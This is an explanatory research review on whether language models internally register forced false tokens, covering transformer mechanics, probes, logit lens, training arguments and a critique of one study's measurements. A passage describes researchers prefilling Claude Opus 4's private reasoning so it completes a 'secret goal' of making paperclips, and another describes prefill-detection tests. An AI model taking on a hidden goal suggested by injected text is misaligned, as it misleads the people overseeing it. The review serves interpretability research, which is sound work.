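# Whether language models internally register conflicts when forced to produce false continuations

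## What it means to force a false continuation, and what would count as noticing it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. To generate text, a sampling program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. Whoever controls the program can make it add a different word instead, and the network then continues from that word.

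Forced decoding means feeding a model a token that someone else chose, called the imposed token, as if it were the next token of the model's own output. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Australia is" would most likely continue with "Canberra", but an experimenter can append "Sydney" instead. The question is whether anything inside the network then marks "Sydney" as wrong. "Mark as wrong" can mean at least four things, and evidence for the weakest of them is often not evidence for the strongest.

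### How a transformer writes

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in detail in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rarer ones into pieces. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) excluded one of seven models because its tokenizer split several answers, so the measurements were taken at the wrong fragment. In the running example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" are each a single token.

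Each token selects a row of numbers from a table. This row, a vector, is what the network works on. In LLaMA-2 13B, one of the models Marín tested, the vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 40 layers, each of which adds two things to it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feedforward output

A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token position at one layer. "The capital of Australia is" has five tokens, so a 40-layer model produces 200 hidden states while processing it.

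The feedforward part handles each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. At each position, the layer computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It then sums contributions from these positions in proportion to their weights. The state at "is" can therefore include information from "capital" and "Australia", but not from anything to its right, because the network sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of exactly zero. Without this mask, training a model to predict the next word would be pointless, because the model could copy that word from its input.

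As the vector at "is" passes through the layers, it gradually changes from representing the word "is" to predicting the next token. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The sampling program either draws a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, then feeds it back in as the sixth position. It caches the keys and values of the first five positions and never recomputes them.

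### The example in numbers

Suppose the forecast at "is" gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.05. These figures are invented, and so is the convenience of letting "inland" take practically all of the rest (a real model would spread it over thousands of tokens). The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

S(x) = −ln p(x | preceding text)

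With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

| Next token | Invented probability | Surprisal in nats | The resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.11 | true |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 3.00 | false |
| inland | just under 0.05 | 3.00 | true |
| scarf | 0.000001 | 13.8 | nonsense |

Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, whichever token then turns up:

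H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The entropy here is about 0.39 nats, most of it from the two 5% options. Entropy is also the average surprisal when tokens are drawn from the model's own forecast, so the 3.00 nats for "Sydney" is about 2.6 more than expected. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) calls this gap excess surprise. The gap matters because a surprisal of 3 nats is unusual after a confident forecast but ordinary after a vague one. If the model had given twenty tokens equal probability, each would have scored 3.00 nats, with no excess.

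### What the network actually receives

Imposing "Sydney" changes only which row of the table goes in at position six. The input includes neither a tag marking the word as an outsider's choice nor its probability of 0.05. Without intervention, the sampling program would pick "Sydney" one time in twenty, and the hidden states would then be identical to those of the forced run. A hallucination can begin this way, though in that case the false word comes from the model's own sampling. A single imposed token therefore cannot carry any trace of having been forced. It can still produce a conflict signal, which is an internal quantity that changes because the token clashes with what the model would otherwise have produced or with facts stored in it.

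Longer insertions give a model more cues that it did not write the text. A prefill is a longer stretch of the model's answer that someone writes for it before it continues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) insert three kinds: a piece of reasoning that breaks off mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete earlier turn that the model never wrote. A passage of that length has a style that may not be the model's, so a finding about prefills can rest on cues that the single word "Sydney" does not provide.

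Single-word experiments also differ from one another. Marín appends either the right answer or a wrong one to a question as a single token and measures the model's internal states there, using the question with nothing appended as a baseline. Asvin G. and Lindsey append one token chosen by its rank in the model's predictions, testing twenty ranks from the most likely token downwards. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) lets the model answer a factual question in up to 256 tokens and replaces every "the" it writes with an unrelated word, so the errors accumulate as the answer goes on.

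### Before, at and after the imposed token

The position just before the imposed token, "is" in the example, holds the forecast that favoured "Canberra", which is one half of the clash. It cannot contain the clash itself, because the mask stops it from using later tokens. In ordinary generation, the network has also finished processing "is" before "Sydney" is attached. If one run continues with "Canberra" and another with "Sydney", all two hundred earlier hidden states are the same in both.

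The network can first compare its forecast with the forced token at "Sydney", where attention can fetch information from "is". Attention in layer 20 reads the earlier position as it stood after layer 19, so the lower layers at "Sydney" have no access to a forecast that formed only near the top of the stack at "is". Either the comparison happens in the later layers, or the network works out the capital of Australia again at "Sydney", from "capital" and "Australia". At "Sydney" the network also forecasts the next token, and this forecast has its own entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that the context is fixed, so any change in entropy between the two forecasts depends only on the appended token.

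At later positions, the effects can spread, and the model may start to correct itself in words. But comparison gets harder because the runs now contain different text, which changes the model's internal states for many reasons unrelated to any conflict. Cetoli compares the eight tokens after each swap with the average over a whole unaltered answer to the same question, and concedes that generating eight more tokens on an unaltered branch for every swap would be more thorough.

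The surprisal of 3.00 nats is the experimenter's calculation, so a high value does not by itself show that the model was surprised. The experimenter took the forecast from "is", looked up the entry for "Sydney", and took a logarithm. Neither the lookup nor the logarithm need have happened inside the network. One could also compute a surprisal for "Sydney" from a printed table of word frequencies, which cannot notice anything. Cetoli leaves the swapped word's own surprisal out of the score because the model did not choose that word, and counts only the tokens that follow. To study the network itself, Asvin G. and Lindsey use surprisal as a label and ask whether the hidden states at the token's own position vary with it.

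### Probes, lenses, patches and steering

Four techniques recur in the evidence. Two of them read hidden states and two alter them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a hidden state, such as whether the current token completes a false statement. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts it as a misuse of probes to infer from their accuracy that a model uses a property, or to infer from low accuracy that the property is absent.

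The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if it were the final one, and shows which tokens score highest there. At "is", it might show the layer at which "Canberra" begins to score higher than "Sydney". The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the final layer, which is often untrue in earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) offers a trained correction and shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the plain lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the plain lens does not work at all on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

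Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another. A researcher would paste the hidden state at "Canberra" in some layer over the state at "Sydney" in the same layer, then measure how far the output moves towards the output of the "Canberra" run. Marín scores this from 0 for no movement to 1 for full recovery. If the output moves, something in the pasted state affects it. The result depends on which layer, component and position the researcher picks, and a null result at single layers does not rule out a mechanism spread over many layers.

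Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states and measuring how the output changes. The vector might be the direction that separates states after surprising tokens from states after expected ones. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that steering Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct along such a surprise direction changed its output entropy. They could also read the entropy itself from the hidden states, but steering along that representation hardly changed the entropy. A quantity can therefore be readable from a model's hidden states without driving the output it seems to describe.

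### Four levels of registering

The claim that a model notices a forced false continuation can mean four things, from weakest to strongest: its hidden state differs from the one after a true continuation, the state encodes that the token was unlikely, the state encodes that the statement is false, or the model uses or reports that signal. Each claim needs its own control, because a weaker one could explain the same result.

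The state at "Sydney" will always differ from the state at "Canberra", because the two words have different rows in the embedding table. This would be true even in an untrained network with random weights. To tell whether the difference means anything more, we need to compare it with the difference between two true tokens. If the state at "Sydney" is no further from the state at "Canberra" than the state at "inland" is, the distance reflects only that different words have different vectors. Probes have the same problem. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that seems to find grammatical category in a model's states when it may only be recognising which word is present. A probe trained to separate "Canberra" from "Sydney" could get a perfect score the same way. One remedy is to keep the word and change the sentence, since "Sydney" is correct after "The largest city in Australia is".

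If the difference survives that, the state may encode surprise, meaning that it carries information about how unlikely the token was given the words before it. Such a signal should come in degrees and track surprisal across many words and contexts, whatever the words mean. The useful control is a random token. "Scarf" is far less likely than "Sydney" but is not a rival answer, so a change that appears for both is a response to out-of-place words in general. The control also guards against misreading Marín's runs with a wrong answer, in which the logit lens comes to score the wrong token far above the right one. The network could be rejecting the word or simply conforming to a word that is now in its text. Marín says the data cannot separate these explanations and identifies the missing experiment as a third forced run with an unrelated word about as common as the answer.

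A continuation can be surprising without being false, so testing whether a model registers falsehood requires comparing the false token with a true one that is equally unlikely. A random token is a poor control because "The capital of Australia is scarf" is not true either. "Inland" and "Sydney" both have a surprisal of 3.00 nats, but only "Sydney" makes the sentence false. A signal that fires for both tracks probability, while one that fires only for "Sydney" may track truth. The evidence is stronger if the signal also fires for falsehoods to which the model assigns high probability, such as popular misconceptions. Such pairs take deliberate work to build because the true continuation is also the probable one in most text.

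A signal at this level can only reflect the facts as the network has stored them, so in a model that had learned that Sydney is the capital, a working falsehood signal would fire at "Canberra". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that a representation be capable of getting things wrong, so this possibility counts in favour of calling the signal a representation. Timing is also a complication, because the sentence is not yet false when "Sydney" appears. It could continue "Sydney's smaller inland neighbour" or "Sydney, according to a common mistake". The word's improbability is settled at once, but its falsehood stays provisional until the clause ends, so an experiment that measures only at the imposed token may be measuring slightly too early.

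The strongest claim is that the model uses the signal. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a set of criteria from the philosopher Harding. One condition is that a pattern of activity carries information about a property, and a second is that the system uses this information for its task. Patching and steering test the second condition directly. Researchers can also delete a direction found by a probe and see whether behaviour suffers, but Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour proves little, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

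A model can also act on a conflict without reporting it. In one of Cetoli's trials, the question was the capital of Australia and "canoe" replaced every "the". Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean" and then gave the right name. It corrected its answer but never said that anyone had swapped a word. Wang and colleagues therefore score resistance and detection separately. Resistance means that the continuation drifts back towards the model's usual answer, and detection means that the model says, when asked, that the inserted text was not its own. A detection score means little without a control run on text the model did write, because a model that disowned everything would catch every insertion. Even a correct report may not come from the signal a researcher has found. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the start of its answer,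 the verdict depended on a comparison between the answer and the topic the model had settled on while reading the question. The model made that comparison only when the verdict was due, and the comparison did not use the surprise representation.

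## What next-token training predicts

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to predict the next token of existing text, and post-training adjusts them further so that the model answers users as an assistant. A conflict signal could arise by accident, but it will be reliable only if training pushes the weights towards computing it. There is one argument that pretraining does not do this and another that it does.

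### Earlier tokens count as given

By the chain rule, the probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of surprisals, one per token, and pretraining minimises this sum over the training text. If a document contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney", then "Sydney" has a surprisal of 3.00 nats under the invented forecast used earlier, which gave it a probability of 0.05. The resulting update makes the model slightly more likely to predict "Sydney" there. Every later term conditions on "Sydney" as part of the context, but none adds its surprisal again or compares it with the earlier forecast.

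During pretraining, the training program always appends the document's real next token, whatever the model would have picked. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Because every token in pretraining is imposed this way, a pretrained model is in the same position when an experimenter forces "Sydney" on it as it was at every step of its training.

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argues that pretraining gives a model no reason to form preferences about the consequences of its output, because the model never generates text that then becomes its input. Asvin G. and Lindsey apply the same reasoning to whether a model recognises its own output. Pretraining contains no text of the model's own to distinguish from other text, so checking a word against an intention would not improve its predictions. The training objective also does not favour truth because, as janus points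 out, it rewards matching the training text, which includes fiction and honest mistakes.

An error could still matter indirectly by making the following words harder to predict, but often it does not. A full stop is about as likely after "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as after the same sentence with "Canberra", and if the text goes on to describe a harbour and an opera house, "Sydney" makes those words easier to predict. When the continuation is equally predictable whether or not the model registers the mistake, registering it does not lower the loss, so training creates no pressure to develop that ability.

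### What a later position can read

Even a model with a reason to compare "Sydney" with its forecast would have trouble getting hold of the forecast. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe the two routes by which information moves between positions in a standard transformer. One is attention, which carries a state from an earlier position into the next layer up at a later one. The other runs through the output:

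final state at "is" → probabilities → chosen token → first state at the next position

The chosen token carries forward only its own identity, not the rest of the distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. The token "Canberra" is the same whether its probability was 0.90 or 0.30. Under forced decoding, the experimenter supplies the token, so it carries nothing that the model computed.

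The remaining route is attention. Each layer's attention reads states from the layer below, so no later position can read the state after the last layer, which produces the forecast. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) identified this restriction in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. Suppose that "Canberra" first becomes readable at "is" after layer 25 of 40. Layer 26 is the first layer at "Sydney" that can read it, which leaves 15 layers to fetch it, compare it with "Sydney" and use the result to affect the next forecast. Attention also passes on only a projection of the earlier state through learned matrices, so a trace of "Canberra" arrives only if those matrices preserve it.

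The model could still recompute the forecast from the five earlier tokens, but it may not have enough layers left. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that take two steps of recall. When a model finished the first step too late for its remaining layers to complete the second, feeding the late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures. A comparison with "Canberra" could fail in the same way if it starts late.

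Tirosh and colleagues also built LIFT, an architecture without the bottleneck. Along with the chosen token, LIFT passes the next position the model's predicted probabilities for the 1,024 most probable tokens, slightly flattened. Such a model would receive both "Sydney" and a high probability for "Canberra" before its first layer. At sizes from 135 million to 1 billion parameters, LIFT beat standard transformers trained on the same number of tokens, and it matched or beat them with equal computing power. The discarded probabilities therefore seem to contain information useful for later predictions that standard transformers do not fully reconstruct. However, Tirosh and colleagues aimed to improve reasoning and did not test imposed falsehoods.

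### Why a predictor should infer its source

The same objective also gives a reason to expect a signal. Text comes from sources of uneven quality, and the words so far are evidence of what kind of source is writing. According to *Simulators*, the training objective amounts to Bayes-optimal conditional inference, meaning predictions that use all the evidence in the context as probability theory requires.

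Suppose that 1% of sources are unreliable. An unreliable source completes the sentence with "Sydney" with probability 0.50, and a reliable one with probability 0.02. After reading "Sydney", an ideal predictor would calculate:

p(unreliable | "Sydney") = (0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0050 / 0.0248 ≈ 0.20

These numbers are also invented, and they make "Sydney" about half as likely overall as in the earlier example. One word has raised the probability of an unreliable source from 1% to about 20%. If both kinds of source err at the same rates on other subjects, the chance that a later claim on another subject is false rises from 2.5% to nearly 12%. A second error would raise the probability of an unreliable source to 86%. A model that keeps using this estimate will predict the rest of the text better than one that does not.

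The estimate changes because of the ratio of 0.50 to 0.02, and the word's improbability does not matter by itself. "Scarf" is far more surprising than "Sydney", but if both kinds of source write it equally rarely, the estimate stays at 1%. The same is true of "inland". The estimate therefore differs from a measure of surprise, and it is not quite a measure of falsehood either. A misspelling could be evidence of a careless source just as a wrong capital is, and after "A common wrong answer is", a reliable source would also write "Sydney", so the word would reveal very little. The argument predicts that the model represents the source, and that false statements are one of several kinds of evidence about it.

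Next-token training should also push the model only weakly toward tracking how reliable a source is. In this example, right after "Sydney" appears, tracking the source reduces the loss on whether the next claim is right or wrong by about 0.09 nats. Because "Sydney" is rare, the average reduction is roughly 0.002 nats per claim. A model can learn such small regularities given enough text, but it would probably learn the capital of Australia long before it learned to track the reliability of its sources.

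A model that registers a conflict may not correct it, because a model that has inferred that its source is unreliable should continue unreliably. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example in *The Persona Selection Model*. They started the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with making paperclips, the stock goal of rogue AI in thought experiments. They think it extremely implausible that post-training instilled this goal. On their account, the model produced a goal that suited the character implied by the text. The inserted words influenced the output as evidence about the character, and the output showed no sign of an objection.

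### A toy model that separates true from false

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a model they could train and analyze. Their premise, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, is that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. As evidence they use 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because labels of this kind mark whether the text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports a cancelled summit therefore adds to the "false" count.

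Each training example in their toy world has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "Australia Canberra Japan Tokyo". Otherwise the generator draws both at random, as in "Australia Paris Japan Lima". A model that has memorised the facts can predict the last token better if it has also worked out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading. When the number of attributes is large, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

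H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The reduction in loss peaks at 0.69 nats when half the examples are true (ρ = 0.5), then falls to 0.056 nats at ρ = 0.99 and zero at ρ = 1.

Their simplest model has one layer with fixed, uniform attention, so the later positions receive an average of what each earlier token contributes. Training produced contributions that cancel when the facts match. With every coefficient set to one for simplicity, they look like this:

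| Token | What it contributes to later positions |
|---|---|
| Australia | + Canberra − Australia |
| Canberra | + Australia − Canberra |
| Paris | + France − Paris |

The terms for "Australia Canberra" add up to zero. The four terms for "Australia Paris" don't cancel, so the state at a later position is a longer vector. Normalisation, a standard transformer operation, then rescales each state to a fixed length. If the third token is "Japan", the state also contains "Tokyo". After a true pair, "Tokyo" makes up a large share of a short vector, so rescaling produces a confident prediction of "Tokyo". After a false pair, the uncancelled terms reduce that share, and "Canberra" ends up tied with "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this construction, a linear probe at the first attribute can separate true from false with the normalisation step but not without it.

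The toy model retrieves "Canberra" a second time, from "Australia", and compares it with the word that actually appeared. This comparison doesn't require reading the earlier prediction, so the limit on what later positions can read doesn't prevent it.

When the team trained all the parameters, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, learning came in two phases. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of examples and then gave the correct attribute high probability even after a false pair. The hidden states began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, quite abruptly, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. The separation was much stronger at the second subject than at the false word, because the model has to predict the last attribute at the second subject and the information is useful there. In four of five runs with three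 layers, the model computed the distinction at the first attribute and copied it forward. An experimenter who looks only at the imposed token could therefore miss a signal that appears a token later.

The setting with only true examples (ρ = 1) matters most for forced decoding. The separation still emerged at ρ = 0.999, though more slowly, but at ρ = 1 it never emerged in the fully trained model. The simplified version did develop it at ρ = 1, because its fixed attention kept mixing in the earlier tokens. When Ravfogel and colleagues let such a model learn where to attend, it learned to attend only to the current token, so it never received the information needed to detect a false pair. Theory supports little more than the claim that pretraining should produce a signal where an error helps predict later text, with no guarantee of one elsewhere.

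It is less clear how far these results extend beyond the toy model. Small transformers trained on pairs of natural-language facts went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, two false sentences before a statement made the correct completion 4.55 times less likely than two true sentences did. Adding the average difference between "true" and "false" states at layer 11 tended to make the correct completion more likely, even after false sentences. The hypothesis predicts both results, but Ravfogel and colleagues doubt that large models use the same circuit. The toy model also defines the true attribute as the frequent one, so a false word is always improbable. It shows how a network could learn to register a mismatch with its own prediction, but that signal may reflect surprise rather than falsehood.

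### Whether errors grow or fade

An older dispute is about what happens after a model generates a bad token. A model trained on real text has to continue its own output during generation. Researchers in the 2010s worried that small mistakes would leave the model continuing text unlike its training data, which would cause more mistakes and steadily degrade the output. They called this problem exposure bias.

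*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested for serious exposure bias by changing the text that a model had to continue. A transformer trained on Wikipedia articles was given a real passage, a passage it had generated, a real passage with the words shuffled, or random words. If exposure bias were serious, real passages should have led to clearly better continuations than the model's own. On automatic measures the advantage was about 1 or 2%, and it did not grow as the passages got longer. Human raters put it at about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the context. He and colleagues also note that teacher forcing, which trains the model on real prefixes, minimises the divergence between the distribution of real text and the distribution the model samples from, so it is not obviously a biased objective.

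Shuffled passages did more damage, but the damage faded as the model wrote more words of its own, which He et al. call self-recovery. In one sample, the model was given 120 scrambled words from an article about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, and went on to write a grammatical sentence about who replaced him in October 1942. He et al. did not measure whether that sentence was true. Self-recovery here means returning to fluent text on the topic, so it does not apply to a false sentence that is already fluent.

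The worry about compounding errors came back with larger models. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, only 37% of 100-token answers would survive. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that all tokens carry equal risk. They propose two error rates:

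p(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, which depend on distant context or general knowledge. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that these make up 5 to 10% of text, and they expect errors on the other tokens to become rarer as context grows. If a 100-token answer has nine key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are always correct, the whole answer is correct about 91% of the time.

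Arbuzov and colleagues expect a grammatical slip to have no consequences, but after an error on a key token such as "Sydney", they expect the following words to agree with the mistake and produce text that is fluent and wrong. They describe such an error as moving the hidden states into a different region. Elsewhere they say that intermediate layers can keep the correct answer after the output has gone wrong, because the hidden states stay where they were. The two descriptions lead to opposite predictions for a forced "Sydney", and they do not explain when each applies. They call their framework a synthesis rather than a derivation, and nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

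Experiments on long, repetitive tasks suggest that a model's mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Gemma 3 12B worked correctly for much longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and so fewer past errors. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. These results need not contradict He and colleagues, because scrambled words carry little information about what a source will say next, whereas a record of wrong answers is good evidence that the next answer will be wrong too. An ideal predictor should therefore discount the scrambled words but predict another wrong answer after a record of them.

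### What post-training changes

Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, gives a model a different reason to notice errors. The model writes an answer, reading its own earlier tokens as input, and a score for the result is used to adjust the weights. If a wrong step lowers the score, catching and repairing it raises the score. Consistent with this, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that earlier work found self-conditioning regardless of model size, but not in thinking mode. In this mode, a model reasons at length before it answers, and developers commonly train that reasoning by rewarding correct final answers.

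Asvin G. and Lindsey argue more broadly that a post-trained model would benefit from detecting whether it wrote the preceding text. Pretraining treats every speaker in a text alike, but post-training usually adjusts only the assistant's turns and often selects them for usefulness rather than likelihood. When the model wrote the preceding text, its own plans are therefore a good guide to what comes next.

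Their measurements support this only in part. Post-trained models respond differently to their own text, while the pretrained model does not, but the difference already appears after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers it did not write. Nothing in that stage rewards a model for recognising its own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey instead suggest a cascade. Training makes the model's predictions more confident in the assistant's turns, so more of the tokens there have low surprise, which makes the next predictions more confident still. This cascade requires sensitivity to surprise, which pretrained models already have, but no representation of who wrote what.

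Marks and colleagues see less of a break between pretraining and post-training. They think the model goes on predicting what a character would write, and post-training mostly refines one character, the assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it suggests how an inference about the speaker could lead to a correction. If the assistant is almost certainly knowledgeable, "Sydney" in its answer is better explained as a slip than as ignorance, and a knowledgeable speaker who slips tends to correct it. The model would then correct the error because it predicts what the inferred speaker would write next, which is also why a pretrained model might add another error. Instructing the model to play someone who is bad at geography should make the correction less likely, even though the model still has the right capital stored.

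## Hidden states and attention when a true and a false answer are compared

To test directly whether a full-size model registers a wrong answer that someone else supplies, researchers can run it twice on one question, once followed by the right answer and once by a wrong one, and compare its internal activity. Arguments about training cannot settle the matter. Marín ran this test with 300 questions and seven models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. In the first version of the study, from early 2026, Marín concluded that models actively suppress the correct answer and do so only above a certain size, but backed away from both conclusions in the July 2026 revision.

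### Three runs and five measurements

The questions are split equally between transport, medicine and finance. For 182 of them, the answer depends on a specific rule. For example, one question is about which number to dial for an ambulance in the United States. The right answer is 911, and the wrong one is 999, the British number. Another 66 have a definite answer that requires less specialised knowledge. The last 52 are neutral, so no fact makes one answer better than the other.

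In each of three runs, Marín takes the hidden state at the last token in every layer: h_q for the question alone, h⁺ with the right answer appended and h⁻ with the wrong one. The simplest comparison is the cosine between the two answer states, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

τ = cos(h⁺, h⁻)

Marín also subtracts the question-only state from each answer state. The result is a displacement, the change that the answer brings about, and the two displacements can differ in direction or in length:

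d⁺ = h⁺ − h_q and d⁻ = h⁻ − h_q

difference in direction: ρ = 1 − cos(d⁺, d⁻)

ratio of lengths: η = |d⁺| / |d⁻|

A linear probe then tries to tell right-answer states from wrong-answer states, layer by layer. The fourth measurement uses the logit lens. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the lens scores of the right and wrong answer tokens in a given state, the lens ratio is

κ = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

and equals 0.5 when the lens favours neither. For attention, Marín marked two sets of words in each item. Deep keywords decide the answer, like "warfarin" in a question about which painkiller a patient can take, and surface keywords, like "headache", do not. The attention share is the part that goes to deep keywords:

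α = attention to deep keywords / attention to deep and surface keywords together

The first version gives these results for the three models that showed an effect:

| Model | cos(d⁺, d⁻) at half depth | Peak probe accuracy | α, right answer | α, wrong answer | Lowest κ, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
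| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The revision adds models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 families, and the ranges barely change. Cosine similarities in the middle layers run from 0.65 to 0.80, and probe peaks from 0.74 to 0.85. Attention shares run from 0.60 to 0.65 with the right answer and from 0.42 to 0.46 with the wrong one.

### Equal lengths, different directions

In LLaMA-2 13B, τ falls from 0.99 at the embedding layer to 0.49 about a third of the way up, then rises to 0.94 at the top. The two displacements keep almost the same length throughout, with η between 0.97 and 1.02, while the angle between them widens to between 37 and 49 degrees, depending on the model. Marín calls this "rotation" and concludes that models encode the correctness of an answer in the direction of a hidden state. If so, a hallucination detector that compared only lengths would miss whether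 an answer is correct.

Unrelated hidden states would produce similar results. If h⁺, h⁻ and h_q all had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, each displacement would have length √2, so η would be exactly 1. The cosine between the displacements would be 0.5, because both contain −h_q. The measured displacements are therefore somewhat more alike than those of unrelated states, and their equal lengths can be explained without reference to which answer is true. η is also an average over 300 questions, so it can be near 1 even if the right answer produces the longer displacement in half of them and the shorter one in the other half.

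The neutral questions are the control. Marín reasoned that if the effect concerns facts, it should be absent there. In LLaMA-2, τ fell to 0.59 on neutral questions and 0.49 on rule-based ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the drop on neutral questions, where no fact is at stake, is about four fifths as large as the drop on rule-based ones. The less specialised questions (0.47) diverged slightly more than the rule-based ones, contrary to the predicted order, but not significantly so. Most of the divergence seems to come from having two different answers in the text, which is the weakest sense in which a model can register a false continuation.

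### A lens that favours whichever answer is there

With the right answer appended, the lens ratio κ rises from 0.50 to between 0.77 and 0.90 in the upper layers. With the wrong answer appended, it falls to 0.08 in the two larger models, which means the lens assigns the wrong token about 11.5 times the probability of the right one. According to the first version, the model retrieves the right answer, detects a conflict with the appended word, and then lowers the probability of the right answer. This would be a strange way to handle an error, because the model would end up giving the wrong answer more probability than the right one after detecting that it is wrong.

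κ measures too little to support this account. It compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. At the low point, a κ of 0.08 means only that the wrong token gets 92% of the two tokens' combined probability, which could be one part in a million. The first version instead describes this as 92% of the intermediate probability. Also, at "Sydney" the network is already predicting what follows that word, a full stop or a comma, so a low score for "Canberra" there is no evidence about which city the model has stored as the capital.

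The lens may also favour "Sydney" there because each layer adds to the word's initial embedding without erasing it, so traces of the word can persist through many layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top choice was often the input token in more than half the layers. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows what information is present in a state, which the model may neither use nor output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also reports that the lens is weak in early layers, but that is not the problem here, because κ is lowest at 85 to 91% of the depth.

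On this reading, each run favours the answer token it contains, whether right or wrong, and a network with no knowledge of emergency numbers could do the same. If a falsehood signal resisted the error, the wrong-answer run should favour its own token less strongly than the right-answer run does. Instead, it does so at least as strongly (0.92, against at most 0.90), although the comparison is rough because the figures come from slightly different layers. The p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ isn't evidence of such a signal either, since it only rules out an average κ of 0.5, and a leftover trace of the token would also move the average away from 0.5.

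The revision does not settle whether the low ratio reflects rejection or conformity, and it lists two missing controls, a run with an unrelated word and a query-only run. Applying κ at the end of the question, before either answer, would show which answer the model initially favoured. This would take little extra work, because the question-only runs already exist. The model may not favour the right answer. For example, one transport question says that the car wash is 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. A small model could easily prefer "walk". The supposedly wrong answer would then match the model's own prediction, and any conflict would arise in the run with the right answer.

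### Whether the answers were single tokens

Marín describes every answer as a single token, but the sample items in the appendix have answers at least a sentence long. In one item, a retired client is choosing between two kinds of bond, and the right answer recommends treasury bonds and explains that high-yield bonds carry too much default risk. The opening words alone, "Treasury bonds", are more than one token.

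The results at the embedding layer suggest that the models read the full answer sentences, not only the first token of each. A hidden state at that layer is just the last token's row in the embedding table, so if the models read only first tokens, the states for "911" and "999" should differ clearly. The first version instead reports a displacement cosine of 1.00 and a length ratio of 1.00 there in all three models. Identical last tokens would produce exactly these values, and every sample answer, right or wrong, ends in a full stop. This would also explain the curve of τ. The states start out the same, diverge as attention brings in two different sentences, and converge again because similar words can follow either full stop.

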